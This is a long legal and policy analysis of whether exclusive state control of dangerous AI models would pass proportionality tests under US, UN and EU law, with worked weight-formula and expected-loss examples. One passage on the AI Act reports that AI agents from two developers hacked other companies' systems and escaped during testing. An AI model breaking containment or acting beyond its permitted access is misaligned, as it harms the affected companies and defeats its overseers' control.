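The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors how states apply the Covenant, has made the ordinary test more demanding for freedom of expression. McGonagle (2011), in *Human Rights Committee*, describes the Committee's general comments as the leading source of guidance on interpreting the Covenant, which gives them more authority than the Siracusa Principles.

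Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), this protection covers all means of spreading information, including electronic ones. A person who publishes a model or uses one to find information would therefore have an arguable claim, even though the comment does not mention AI. A state that restricts this freedom must use "the least intrusive instrument" that might achieve its protective aim. It must also show the precise nature of the threat "in specific and individualized fashion" and establish "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

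To satisfy this, an agency would have to show what a particular model, or a well-defined class of models, lets people do. Citing the dangers of AI in general would not be enough. The required connection is harder to prove. Publishing a model's weights hurts nobody until someone decides to misuse them, and an attacker who wants to use a pathogen still has to obtain materials and carry out laboratory work. Each of these steps makes the connection less direct. An experiment in which novices succeed with the model and fail without it would help the state's case, because it would show that those steps do not stop people who have the model.

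Two cases in the comment show how the Committee applies necessity. It found that Canada could not protect a language community by banning commercial advertising in another language if other measures would protect the community without restricting expression. It accepted the transfer of a Canadian teacher to a post outside the classroom. The teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, and the transfer was meant to protect children of that faith in the school district. The second case suggests that a "direct and immediate" connection does not have to involve imminent violence. The measure was also fairly mild, because the teacher remained employed.

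The Committee also says that restrictions on websites and other systems for spreading information should target specific content, and that generic bans on particular sites or systems are incompatible with the Covenant. American law instead encourages legislators to write content-neutral rules, such as a general cap on computing power. A ban on releasing instructions for specified weapons would fit General Comment 34 better than such a cap. A country that must satisfy both standards would need to define the dangerous capability narrowly and have evidence ready to meet strict scrutiny.

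Other passages would count against a single holder. The Committee opposes state monopolies over the media and wants broadcasting licences to follow objective, clear and non-discriminatory criteria. It also says that official secrets laws should generally not cover scientific progress. The media comparison is persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use to learn about the world, but weak for a specialised model that designs viruses, because hardly anyone depends on one for news or public debate.

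Restrictions on chips and data centres affect expression only indirectly. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, applies the Covenant's test to export controls. It accepts that national security is often a legitimate reason for them, but notes that they can deprive people of computing power in countries unconnected to the threat, and would count that loss when judging proportionality. Under this approach, a government that regulated hardware would still face review, which it could largely avoid in the United States.

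### General Comment 25: the freedom to do research

Scientists also have a claim under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty the United States has not ratified. The treaty protects everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs. *General comment No. 25* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interprets this right as including a right to take part in science. Under that interpretation, researchers may set up independent institutions, choose their own aims and methods and, in principle, publish their results.

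Limits on a right must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the right. If several measures are "reasonably capable" of achieving the aim, the state must choose the least restrictive, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. The phrase "reasonably capable" supports the case for milder controls, because it suggests that the state must prefer a less restrictive measure even if it is slightly less effective than the strictest one.

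The Committee distinguishes between the applications of science and its content. States may limit applications to keep products safe, and they may limit the research process to protect human subjects. Any limit on the content of research carries "a strict burden of justification". The precautionary principle lets authorities act before science has settled whether a danger is real, and the Committee gives it a broader role for applications than for research.

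In AI development, selling access to a model is an application and studying why models acquire dangerous abilities is research, but training a new model can be both. Exclusive control would restrict all three activities for everyone except the holder. A government could reduce the burden of exclusive control by letting outside scientists study the model under supervision, since this would limit how they do their research more than what they study.

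The Committee observes that international drug conventions have classified some substances as harmful and medically worthless on too little evidence. There is credible evidence, for example, that cannabis can treat certain epilepsies. The Committee treats a ban on research into such substances as a limit that states must justify, and it asks states to revise their policies regularly. A list of forbidden AI capabilities would need the same regular revision, especially if a ban stopped independent scientists from producing the evidence that could overturn it.

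### Proportionality in the European Union

Proportionality is binding law in the EU, and the Court of Justice can annul legislation that fails the test. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union forbids the EU to go further than necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on individual freedoms must also have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others.

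Three Charter freedoms matter most for AI. Users and publishers could rely on freedom of expression and information (Article 11), scientists on freedom of research (Article 13) and developers on the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16). Which freedom they invoke matters because judges review some kinds of restriction more closely than others.

In *Fedesa and Others* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a ban on giving five hormones to farm animals. Drug companies and their trade association argued that scientific evidence showed the hormones were safe. They also predicted a black market and heavy losses, and proposed informing consumers as a milder measure. The court stated the proportionality test in full, including the duty to choose the least onerous measure when several are appropriate.

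The Court then applied the test very leniently. The legislature had broad discretion over agricultural policy, so the companies could win only if the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". The Court refused to order an inquiry into the science, because national authorities disagreed about the danger and the legislature could respond to that disagreement. It accepted that a partial ban would need costly checks that might not work, which the companies did not dispute. It also accepted that labels would not remove the trade barriers created by different national rules. The Court considered the ban's aims important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences" for some traders.

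An AI regulator could easily meet this standard. It could point to disagreement among experts about a model's danger and argue that inspecting several licensed developers would be expensive and unreliable. It would not have to prove that the model was dangerous or try a licensing system first.

The Court of Justice of the European Union demanded much more in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. An Irish campaign group challenged the directive, and more than 11,000 people joined a parallel case in Austria. The Court reviewed the directive strictly because privacy was an important right and the interference affected nearly everyone in Europe, and it declared the whole directive invalid.

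The directive passed the suitability test because the judges thought the records would still be of some use, even though criminals could use anonymous means of communication. An EU restriction on commercial AI models could therefore be suitable even while some open-weight models remained available, as long as it reduced the danger. Under American strict scrutiny, a comparable gap would count more heavily against a law, as it did in the video game case.

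The directive failed on necessity. The Court agreed that fighting terrorism and serious crime was "of the utmost importance", but held that this aim could not by itself justify keeping everyone's records. The legislature had not required any link between the people affected and a threat to public security. It had set no objective criteria for official access and had not required a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. It had given no reason for keeping different kinds of data equally long, and it had let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data.

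The judges asked whether the legislature had confined the measure closely enough to its purpose, without identifying another measure that would have caught as many criminals. Under this approach, a law that gave one institution control of every model above a computing threshold would be vulnerable to challenge if many of those models were harmless. The law would need objective criteria for the capabilities it covered, independent approval of access, a time limit that fitted the danger, and security rules that the institution could not relax to save money.

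The two judgments differ mainly because of the rights involved and the seriousness of the interference. A developer that complained only of lost sales would probably face a standard close to the more lenient one in the hormone case. Scientists prevented from publishing, or millions of users cut off from a source of information, could ask for strict review. Exclusive control would affect all these groups, so a court would have good reason to review it strictly. EU law does not rule out exclusive control in principle, since the Court has upheld some national gambling monopolies.

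### The AI Act's power to take a model off the market

The EU already has a power over AI models that judges could review in this way. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
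- restrict the model's supply on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The phrase "serious and substantiated concern" appears only in the provision on reducing risk. Recalling a model is the harshest measure, but it has no evidence requirement of its own and must only meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. A company could argue that the Commission needs at least as much evidence to recall a model as to ask for better safeguards, and proportionality supports that argument.

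Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* records that the definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and other interests. The Commission could therefore act before harm occurred, but it would need to explain why the harm was foreseeable.

The Act provides several milder steps. The Commission can first request documents, and *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk) requires it to state the legal basis, purpose, information sought and deadline. It can then evaluate the model with help from independent experts. Before requesting a measure, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. But the dialogue is optional, and Article 93 does not expressly require officials to try each step before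 a recall. They would have to infer that duty from the words "necessary and appropriate" and the general principle of proportionality.

Providers also have procedural rights, which come from the EU's law on product inspections, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Under that law a company can demand reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, a hearing beforehand. A company fined for ignoring a request could also challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

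The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. By mid-October, Euronews was reporting on the first case in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies' systems, and the AI Office was looking into both developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some lawyers argued that the Act exempts research and so may not cover the testing during which the agents escaped. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales.

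The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model therefore appears to be untested. These incidents would also be an awkward first case for using it, because removing a model from the European market would protect customers, but the developer could continue to test it on its own computers, where a similar escape could happen again. If the aim were to prevent escapes during testing, better containment would be less restrictive and more suitable than a recall.

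Article 93 is also much narrower than exclusive control. It applies to one provider's model at a time and limits supply on the EU market. It does not let the Commission choose a sole holder or forbid everyone else from training a comparable model, and the EU would need new legislation to do either.

### The three tests compared

The table sets strict scrutiny beside the Siracusa Principles, read with General Comment 34, and the two levels of EU review.

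| | US strict scrutiny | Siracusa Principles and General Comment 34 | EU proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | The government must justify the law. | The state must justify the limit. | Loose review: the challenger must show a manifest error. Strict review: the EU must show close limits on the measure. |
| Proof | An actual problem and a causal link, with more room for prediction on national security. | Objective reasons and, for expression, a precise threat with a direct and immediate connection. | Loose: disagreement among authorities may be enough. Strict: a link between the people affected and the danger. |
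| Milder measures | The government must prove that they would work less well. | The state must use the least restrictive means that achieves its purpose. | Loose: the legislature may reject them unless it is plainly wrong. Strict: the law must stay within what is strictly necessary. |
| Balancing | No separate step. | Required, and the limit must not endanger the essence of the right. | Required, and the law must respect the essence of the right. |
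| Deference | Little, except on questions of national security. | The Committee makes its own assessment. | Wide in areas such as farm policy, narrow when the interference with rights is serious. |

The balancing step could decide a close case. Suppose the government proves that a biology model lets novices make a dangerous virus, and that no licensing system would contain the danger as well as restricting the model to a single holder. Suppose also that hundreds of laboratories use the model to develop vaccines. Exclusive control would probably survive strict scrutiny, which has no further formal step. A court applying the full proportionality test would still have to compare the attacks prevented with the vaccines lost or delayed, and it could strike the measure down.

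Deference also varies within Europe. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, often gives national authorities some latitude, known as a margin of appreciation. The Human Rights Committee rejects that approach for freedom of expression. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* adds that a state claiming to be a pioneer in a new technology bears "special responsibility for striking the right balance". Judges would probably cite that passage in a case involving a country that hosted the only holder of an AI capability.

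The test with the strictest wording has weaker enforcement than the others. American courts and the Court of Justice can invalidate a law. The Human Rights Committee can find that a state has violated the Covenant but cannot annul legislation, and a government determined to keep exclusive control could ignore its finding.

### Companies that withhold their own models

None of these tests directly binds a company that decides not to release its own model. The First Amendment restrains government, and the Covenant binds the states that have joined it. The EU Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they carry out EU law. The Court of Justice has applied a few Charter rights, such as the ban on discrimination, in disputes between private parties, but a refusal to release a model would not normally involve them. A developer can therefore withhold a model without proving that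 it is dangerous or that vetted access would fail.

The Global Network Initiative points out that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. That responsibility is not a legal duty to give anyone access. Pattison and colleagues want new rules to require online platforms to use the least restrictive means when they block AI agents, but their proposal would not cover a withheld model. It concerns whether an agent may use a service on behalf of someone already entitled to use it, and nobody is entitled to use a model that its developer has never offered.

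States may have duties to act where companies do not. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from private conduct that impairs freedom of expression, as far as that right can apply between private parties. It also asks them to prevent private media monopolies that threaten a diversity of views. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says everyone should have equal access to the applications of science, particularly those needed for other rights. If one company held a model that could find treatments for neglected diseases, a government might have to consider subsidies or supervised access for hospitals, but neither committee's comment gives a researcher a right to demand the model's weights.

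The position changes when the state makes the decision. If a law names a private company as the only lawful holder of a capability, the state is restricting everyone else and must justify excluding them. An order to withhold a model is also a state restriction. Informal pressure is harder to review, because officials may leave no law or written decision for a court to examine. The Siracusa Principles require a clear and public law for every limit on rights, so a government that obtained exclusive control through private requests to developers could fail on that ground alone, even if the restriction was necessary.

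## How to judge necessity when a danger is extreme but uncertain

Under any of the three tests, a state that wants exclusive control has to compare that control with milder measures. The comparison is difficult even when both sides agree on the facts, because a milder measure nearly always works slightly less well. It is harder still when the danger could be enormous and nobody knows how likely it is.

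### The equal-effectiveness problem

Under the usual wording, a restriction is unnecessary if another measure would be equally effective and would burden the right less. Suppose that licensing three secure laboratories to use an AI capability would prevent 95 per cent of the attacks that limiting it to a single holder would prevent. A court that takes "equally effective" literally must reject licensing as an alternative, so exclusive control passes the necessity test. Almost any severe measure would pass in the same way, since a ban usually prevents a little more harm than anything short of a ban. If the court decides that 95 per cent is close enough, it has judged that the remaining attacks matter less than the laboratories' freedom, and that kind of balancing is supposed to be a separate step.

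*Necessity and proportionality* (Bilchitz, 2014) describes courts reading "equally effective" both loosely and literally when they compare a restriction with its alternatives. Germany once banned sweets made of puffed rice and cocoa powder because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the ban, reasoning that a label would protect shoppers equally effectively. That was not literally true, because some shoppers do not read labels. Israel's Supreme Court applied the standard literally in the West Bank barrier case, so the army's route passed the necessity test merely because the alternatives offered somewhat less security.

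The test can also be too demanding, because someone can always think of a slightly milder measure. Germany required health warnings on cigarette packets, and its Constitutional Court readily upheld them. Bilchitz points out that the state could have made tobacco companies pay for a public advertising campaign instead. The campaign would probably have worked better without requiring warnings on the packets, so a court applying the test strictly would have had to strike the warnings down.

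Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, applies the necessity test literally. He leaves any alternative that costs more or achieves less to the balancing stage, and Bilchitz objects that the necessity test then rules out almost nothing. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy is more flexible in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, where he compares measures that are "broadly speaking, equally suitable", but that phrase does not settle how large a difference a court may overlook. Other judges keep the strict wording and then demand less evidence or defer to the legislature. Bilchitz rejects both approaches, because quietly relaxing the evidence required makes it unclear what the evidence has to prove, and deferring leaves the question to the body whose measure is under challenge.

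His own "moderate" version of necessity borrows from a 2009 Canadian case about a religious community that refused to have photographs on driving licences. Under this version, a court first lists the feasible alternatives and explains what it counts as feasible. It keeps those that would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", even if less fully. It then estimates how much each would burden the right, and decides whether the government's measure is the best overall. The Canadian judges still upheld the photograph rule, so the government can still win under the looser wording.

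Bilchitz accepts that the last step of the necessity test involves balancing, but only between one measure and another. The final stage of the proportionality test is wider, because the court must decide whether the aim justifies the harm at all. Dieter Grimm, a former German constitutional judge, gives the example of a law that lets police shoot someone dead when nothing else will protect a piece of property. The shooting is necessary for that aim, so a court can reject the law only at the final stage. Grimm wants to keep all balancing at that stage, since judges may otherwise pass off value judgments as findings of fact. Bilchitz replies that judges cannot compare measures without making value judgments, so they should make them openly.

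The moderate version also limits how far a government can use a lack of resources as an excuse. In a 1995 South African case, the state defended whipping young offenders partly by arguing that it lacked the resources for other sentences. The Constitutional Court examined the alternatives for itself and said that the state should make resources available. On this reasoning, a government could not easily dismiss licences for AI developers just because it had hired too few inspectors.

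Moderate necessity suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes. A label has substantially achieved its aim even if 5 per cent of shoppers remain confused, but the same may not be true of a licensing system that leaves 5 per cent of a danger to millions of people in place. A court therefore needs a way to compare the size of the shortfall with the burden on freedom, and to allow for doubt about both.

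### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses balancing as a fraction:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the freedom, and the bottom line describes the competing public interest. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the freedom, and I₂ is how seriously the public interest would suffer without the measure. A is the abstract weight of each principle, which is its importance regardless of the case. The right to life, for example, outweighs the general freedom to do as one likes. R is the reliability of the evidence on each side.

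Alexy scores seriousness as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Reliability is 1 for reliable evidence, ½ for plausible evidence and ¼ for a claim that is merely not evidently false. If W is above 1, the freedom prevails and the measure is unlawful. If W is below 1, the public interest prevails. If W is exactly 1, the result is a stalemate and the legislature may choose whether to adopt the measure. The seriousness scores double at each step because Alexy thinks the strength of a right against interference grows more than proportionately as the interference becomes more serious.

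Alexy applies the formula to the German court's 1994 decision to uphold the criminal ban on cannabis. The court found the legislature's beliefs about the drug's dangers "maintainable", which he scores as ½. The danger to public health could score at most 4, so the denominator was at most 2. The interference was certain, so R₁ was 1. Since the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that the interference was at most moderate.

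That inference also exposes a weakness, because Alexy worked out the seriousness of the ban from the result, and somebody facing prison for possessing cannabis might well call the interference serious. As Alexy says, the numbers stand for judgments that lawyers still have to defend with arguments. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality*, a critical article, adds that his theory captures only one interpretation of the test and does not represent the German court's practice as a whole. The formula is therefore most useful for showing which judgment a result depends on.

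### The formula applied to a cyber capability

Suppose a government wants one agency to be the only lawful holder of models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The interference is serious (4), because the law would shut out every other developer, security company and researcher, and the evidence for this is reliable (1), because exclusion is what the law is for. The danger, an attack that disables hospitals and power grids, is also serious (4). The evidence for it is only plausible (½), because the models have succeeded in simulated networks and nobody knows how attackers would fare against real defenders. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out:

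W = (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × ½) = 2

Exclusive control fails. If better tests made the evidence of danger reliable, W would fall to 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the legislature could choose whether to impose exclusive control.

The government could instead rely on the same plausible evidence and choose vetted access, which lets users who pass checks keep using the models. If that interference is moderate, W is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the measure is lawful straight away. The table gives W for each combination when the danger is serious and the measure would deal with it.

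| Interference with freedom | Reliable evidence of danger | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, such as exclusive control | 1 (allowed) | 2 (fails) | 4 (fails) |
| Moderate, such as vetted access | ½ (allowed) | 1 (allowed) | 2 (fails) |
| Light, such as disclosure | ¼ (allowed) | ½ (allowed) | 1 (allowed) |

Abstract weights can also change the result. A government might argue that the danger deserves double weight because lives are at stake on one side and mostly business freedom on the other. Exclusive control would then score 4 ÷ 4 = 1 on plausible evidence and survive. The argument would be weaker against a researcher who relied on freedom of expression, which also has a high abstract weight.

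The choice of baseline matters even more. Alexy measures the public interest by what would happen if the state left the freedom alone. If vetted access is already in force, rejecting exclusive control would leave only the danger that vetting fails to stop. If that danger is moderate, W is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 even on reliable evidence, and exclusive control fails. A government that compares exclusive control with no regulation at all credits it with protection that vetting already provides.

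The scale also handles extreme dangers poorly, because the health risks of smoking and the collapse of a country's power supply both score 4. Alexy offers a finer, nine-step scale, from 1 for a very trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. On that scale, a very serious danger supported by plausible evidence scores 128. Exclusive control fails if a court rates its interference as very serious (256), reaches a stalemate if moderately serious (128), and passes if less serious (64). The result therefore depends on fine distinctions that few judges could defend with confidence.

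Reliability is also different from probability. An agency might have excellent evidence that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a thousand. That evidence would score 1 for reliability, but the formula has no separate term for the low probability.

### Comparing expected losses

An expected-loss comparison multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the certain costs. The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that a catastrophic cyberattack and the worst abuse by a sole holder would each cost $1 trillion, and that vetted access with several licensed holders is the next-best measure.

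| Per year | Vetted access | Exclusive control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophic attack | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss from attacks | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Extra cost of shutting out other users | none | $1.5 billion |
| Extra chance of catastrophic abuse by the holder | none | 0.1% |
| Expected loss from that abuse | none | $1 billion |
| Total | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The cost of shutting out users includes leaving unrepaired the flaws that outside defenders would have found and fixed with the model. The agency might abuse the model by spying on the government's opponents or sabotaging foreign infrastructure. Exclusive control is better by $0.5 billion a year. It would be worse by the same amount if either the extra chance of abuse were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, or better vetting reduced the chance of an attack under vetted access from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent.

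In general, exclusive control is worth having if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C + q × B

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of catastrophe under the next-best measure and under exclusive control, L is the loss from a catastrophe, C is the cost of excluding everyone else, q is the extra chance of abuse and B is the loss from abuse. With the figures in the table, the right-hand side is $2.5 billion, so exclusive control has to reduce the yearly chance of an attack by at least 0.25 percentage points more than vetted access does.

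Nobody can precisely measure the chance of an unprecedented attack. Experiments can show what a model enables people to do, but the yearly risk also depends on how many people would try and how well defenders would respond. A court should be suspicious of a government that offers a single figure. It would learn more from the range of estimates that experts consider reasonable and the point in that range at which exclusive control stops being worthwhile. If nearly every reasonable estimate supports exclusive control, the exact figure matters little. If the answer changes within the range, the government has not shown that exclusive control is better than vetting.

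A total also does not show who bears the loss. A measure that saves the public $3 billion by taking away a few people's freedom to publish may produce a net gain and still violate their rights. An expected-loss comparison can inform the final stage of proportionality but cannot replace that stage.

### The precautionary principle in EU courts

EU law lets authorities act before anyone can calculate such figures, by invoking the precautionary principle. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Authorities must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing, and review the measure as the science develops. The Commission says that a total ban is not always a proportionate response to a potential risk, but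 is sometimes the only possible one.

The leading case concerns the small doses of antibiotics that farmers had for years added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives and left four others on the market. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the banned four, virginiamycin, challenged the ban, arguing that the EU was pursuing an unrealistic "zero risk" policy for political reasons.

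In 2002 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, ruled against Pfizer and upheld a ban on antibiotic additives. Its press release, published by Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), sets out the test. Authorities may act before a danger is fully apparent, but not on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the urgency allows. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, but may not set the acceptable level at zero.

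Pfizer had a good scientific argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. The committee had also said that a full assessment needed figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. The court held that the Council could depart from this advice if it examined the evidence carefully and impartially. Segnana (2002) points out in *The Precautionary Principle* that the Council's reasons also had to be at least as scientifically rigorous as the advice it was rejecting. The Council met this standard by relying on other research, including a Danish study on live rats. The court also gave weight to the fact that resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread.

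A government could use this judgment to defend an AI restriction before any attack had happened, but it would need an assessment by independent experts who published their reasoning. A private briefing from its own officials would not be enough, because the court refused to treat another EU committee's analysis as scientific advice when that committee was not independent and did not publish its work. If the official testing body found no immediate danger, ministers could still act, but they would have to answer its findings in equal scientific detail.

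In the companion case, which Alpharma brought over the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, the court let the Council rely on research into other antibiotics of the same class, although the scientific committee had given no opinion on that product. On the same reasoning, an AI regulator might restrict a new model without testing it fully if tests of closely related models had revealed a dangerous ability. A rule that covered every model above a computing threshold would be harder to defend this way, because models of the same size can have very different abilities.

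The precautionary principle also leaves open who must produce the evidence. The Commission accepts that a company must show its product is safe if the product needs approval before sale, as medicines do. For other products, the authorities may have to demonstrate the danger, and the Commission says that shifting the burden to producers cannot be a general rule. A licensing system for AI could reasonably put the burden on developers, because those who met it would get a licence. Under exclusive control, a developer could prove its model safe and still be unable to offer it, so the case for shifting the burden is much weaker.

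Pfizer's claim was mainly commercial, and farmers could use the four antibiotics still on the market. The court reviewed the Council's conclusions only for obvious errors, much as the Court of Justice had done with the hormone ban, so the judgment is a weaker guide to restrictions on research or publishing.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting for evidence may sometimes be fatal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless that civilisation changes how it governs itself. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this beforehand. Bostrom thinks cities would not have survived for long if anyone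 could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials.

The argument depends on three features of the present world, which Nick Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world has no effective way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. If a technology made destruction easy, somebody would use it. Punishment afterwards would be useless, so the world would need extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance or both.

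This helps to explain why a state might restrict a capability instead of punishing its misuse, and why it might act before the first disaster. It gives much less support to exclusive control of a particular AI model. Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he does not identify one. Under the Pfizer test, a government would still need a scientific assessment showing that this model might be that dangerous. Also, anyone can build the weapon at home in his example. If an AI capability were that easy to reproduce, making one agency its only lawful holder would do little, and the state would have to watch everyone else too.

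### Could a tiny chance of catastrophe justify any control?

Arguments for controls are harder to limit when they rest on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. Suppose a restriction reduces the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 8,000 lives a year, not counting future generations. The same arithmetic could justify banning programming courses, since someone who attends one might someday build a dangerous system. If a government could make up the probability, it could justify taking away almost any freedom this way.

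The ban on conjecture in the Pfizer case blocks many claims of extreme danger, because the government must show some scientific basis for a risk before the size of the risk counts. Alexy's scale has a similar effect, because it caps the score for even the worst danger, and weak evidence lowers that score. Under either limit, a court that requires evidence will sometimes reject a correct warning, and Bostrom worries that society may not get a second chance.

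Another reply is that concentrated power carries catastrophic risks too. A single holder might use its capability to seize power or start a war, or a thief might steal the only copy of a capability that no one else knows how to defend against. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and global government could entrench a tyranny. If exclusive control reduces one annual risk of extinction by one in a million and increases another by two in a million, it causes 8,000 expected deaths a year instead of preventing them. Raising L and B together in the inequality above makes the ordinary costs in C unimportant, so the result depends on which risk changes more.

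The reply does not prove that the two risks are equal. A government might have laboratory evidence that a model helps people make weapons, while its critics had only a general fear of tyranny. It would be wrong to treat that fear as cancelling the evidence. Critics could strengthen their case with the record of how earlier sole holders behaved. The government could strengthen its own by reducing q, for example by requiring a judge's approval for each use, admitting outside inspectors and dividing the access keys between separate bodies. Neither side may fairly multiply its own worst case by a guessed probability and leave out the other side's worst case.

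### Why temporary measures need less proof

A temporary restriction does less damage if it proves mistaken. With the invented figures above, shutting out other users for six months would cost $0.75 billion, compared with $15 billion over ten years. The state can also use the time to run the tests it lacks. A short delay leaves it able to choose either release or a longer restriction, because it can lift an order later but cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

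German judges relied partly on this reasoning during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021 a federal law imposed night curfews and limits on private gatherings wherever new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people in a week. The restrictions ended locally when infections fell, and all of them expired on 30 June. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) explains that, because scientific knowledge was tentative and lives were at stake, the legislature needed only a "tenable" assessment of the available evidence. Challengers had to point to a milder measure that would have been "as clearly effective". The court also counted the limit of about two months in the law's favour, because shorter restrictions on freedom are generally less severe.

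The legislature still had evidence. A public health institute was collecting infection data, and expert organisations largely agreed that reducing contact slowed the virus. The judges were nevertheless very lenient towards the legislature. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that brought one of the complaints, observed that the judges stressed the legislature's wide latitude at almost every point.

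In Alexy's formula, a six-month period of exclusive control might count as a moderate rather than a serious interference. With plausible evidence, W would then fall from 2 to 1, and the legislature could adopt the six-month period. A short duration does not guarantee the lower score, since the German court called the curfews a serious interference even though they were short. A company that needs a model for one product may lose its whole market in six months, while a researcher may only have to postpone a project.

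Under World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may adopt a measure provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission interprets "provisional" to mean that the measure's duration depends on scientific progress, not on a fixed date. That could work for restrictions on antibiotics, because independent laboratories can keep studying them. But exclusive control of an AI model might prevent outsiders from producing the evidence needed to end that control, and the measure could then remain "provisional" indefinitely.

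The antibiotic ban began as an interim measure that the EU could reconsider after further research, but the EU went on to ban all antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006. A temporary AI monopoly could become permanent for worse reasons, because the holder would gain influence while rival teams dispersed and lost their expertise. Setting a fixed expiry date, giving independent testers access and requiring new evidence for every renewal would make that less likely. If the government asked for a second six months on the same evidence as the first, a court should apply the standard of proof for a lasting restriction.

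## What persuaded courts to accept monopolies and bans on hazardous things

In cases about medicines, gambling, live fish and the hydrogen bomb, courts have already decided how much proof a lasting monopoly or ban requires. In each, a government argued that no milder rule would work, and the challenger stood to lose a business or the freedom to publish.

### Bavaria's limit on new pharmacies

In the 1950s, Bavaria's Pharmacies Act restricted the number of pharmacies. Officials could license a new one only if the public needed it for its supply of medicines, it was financially sound, and it would not take so much trade from neighbouring pharmacies that they could no longer operate properly. The state feared that pharmacists who were short of money would become careless with medicines.

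A qualified pharmacist whom officials had turned away challenged the Act and won. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958), the judges required more justification the more a law interfered with a person's choice of occupation:

- Rules on how people do their work need only a sensible reason connected with the common good.
- Entry qualifications, such as training, must be in proportion to the aim of having the work done properly.
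- Closed entry, which shuts out even qualified people, is generally lawful only to prevent serious dangers to an extremely important public interest. Those dangers must be "provable or highly probable".

A legislature could impose a more severe kind of restriction only by showing that the milder kind would very probably fail. The judges were particularly suspicious of closed entry because it is hard to see how one more competent pharmacist could harm the public. They thought the real motive might be to protect existing pharmacists from competition, which could never justify such a rule.

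Bavaria could not meet this standard. Switzerland let pharmacists open shops wherever they liked, and the judges saw no sign that public health had suffered there. Bavaria could also supervise pharmacists more closely and regulate how they sold medicines.

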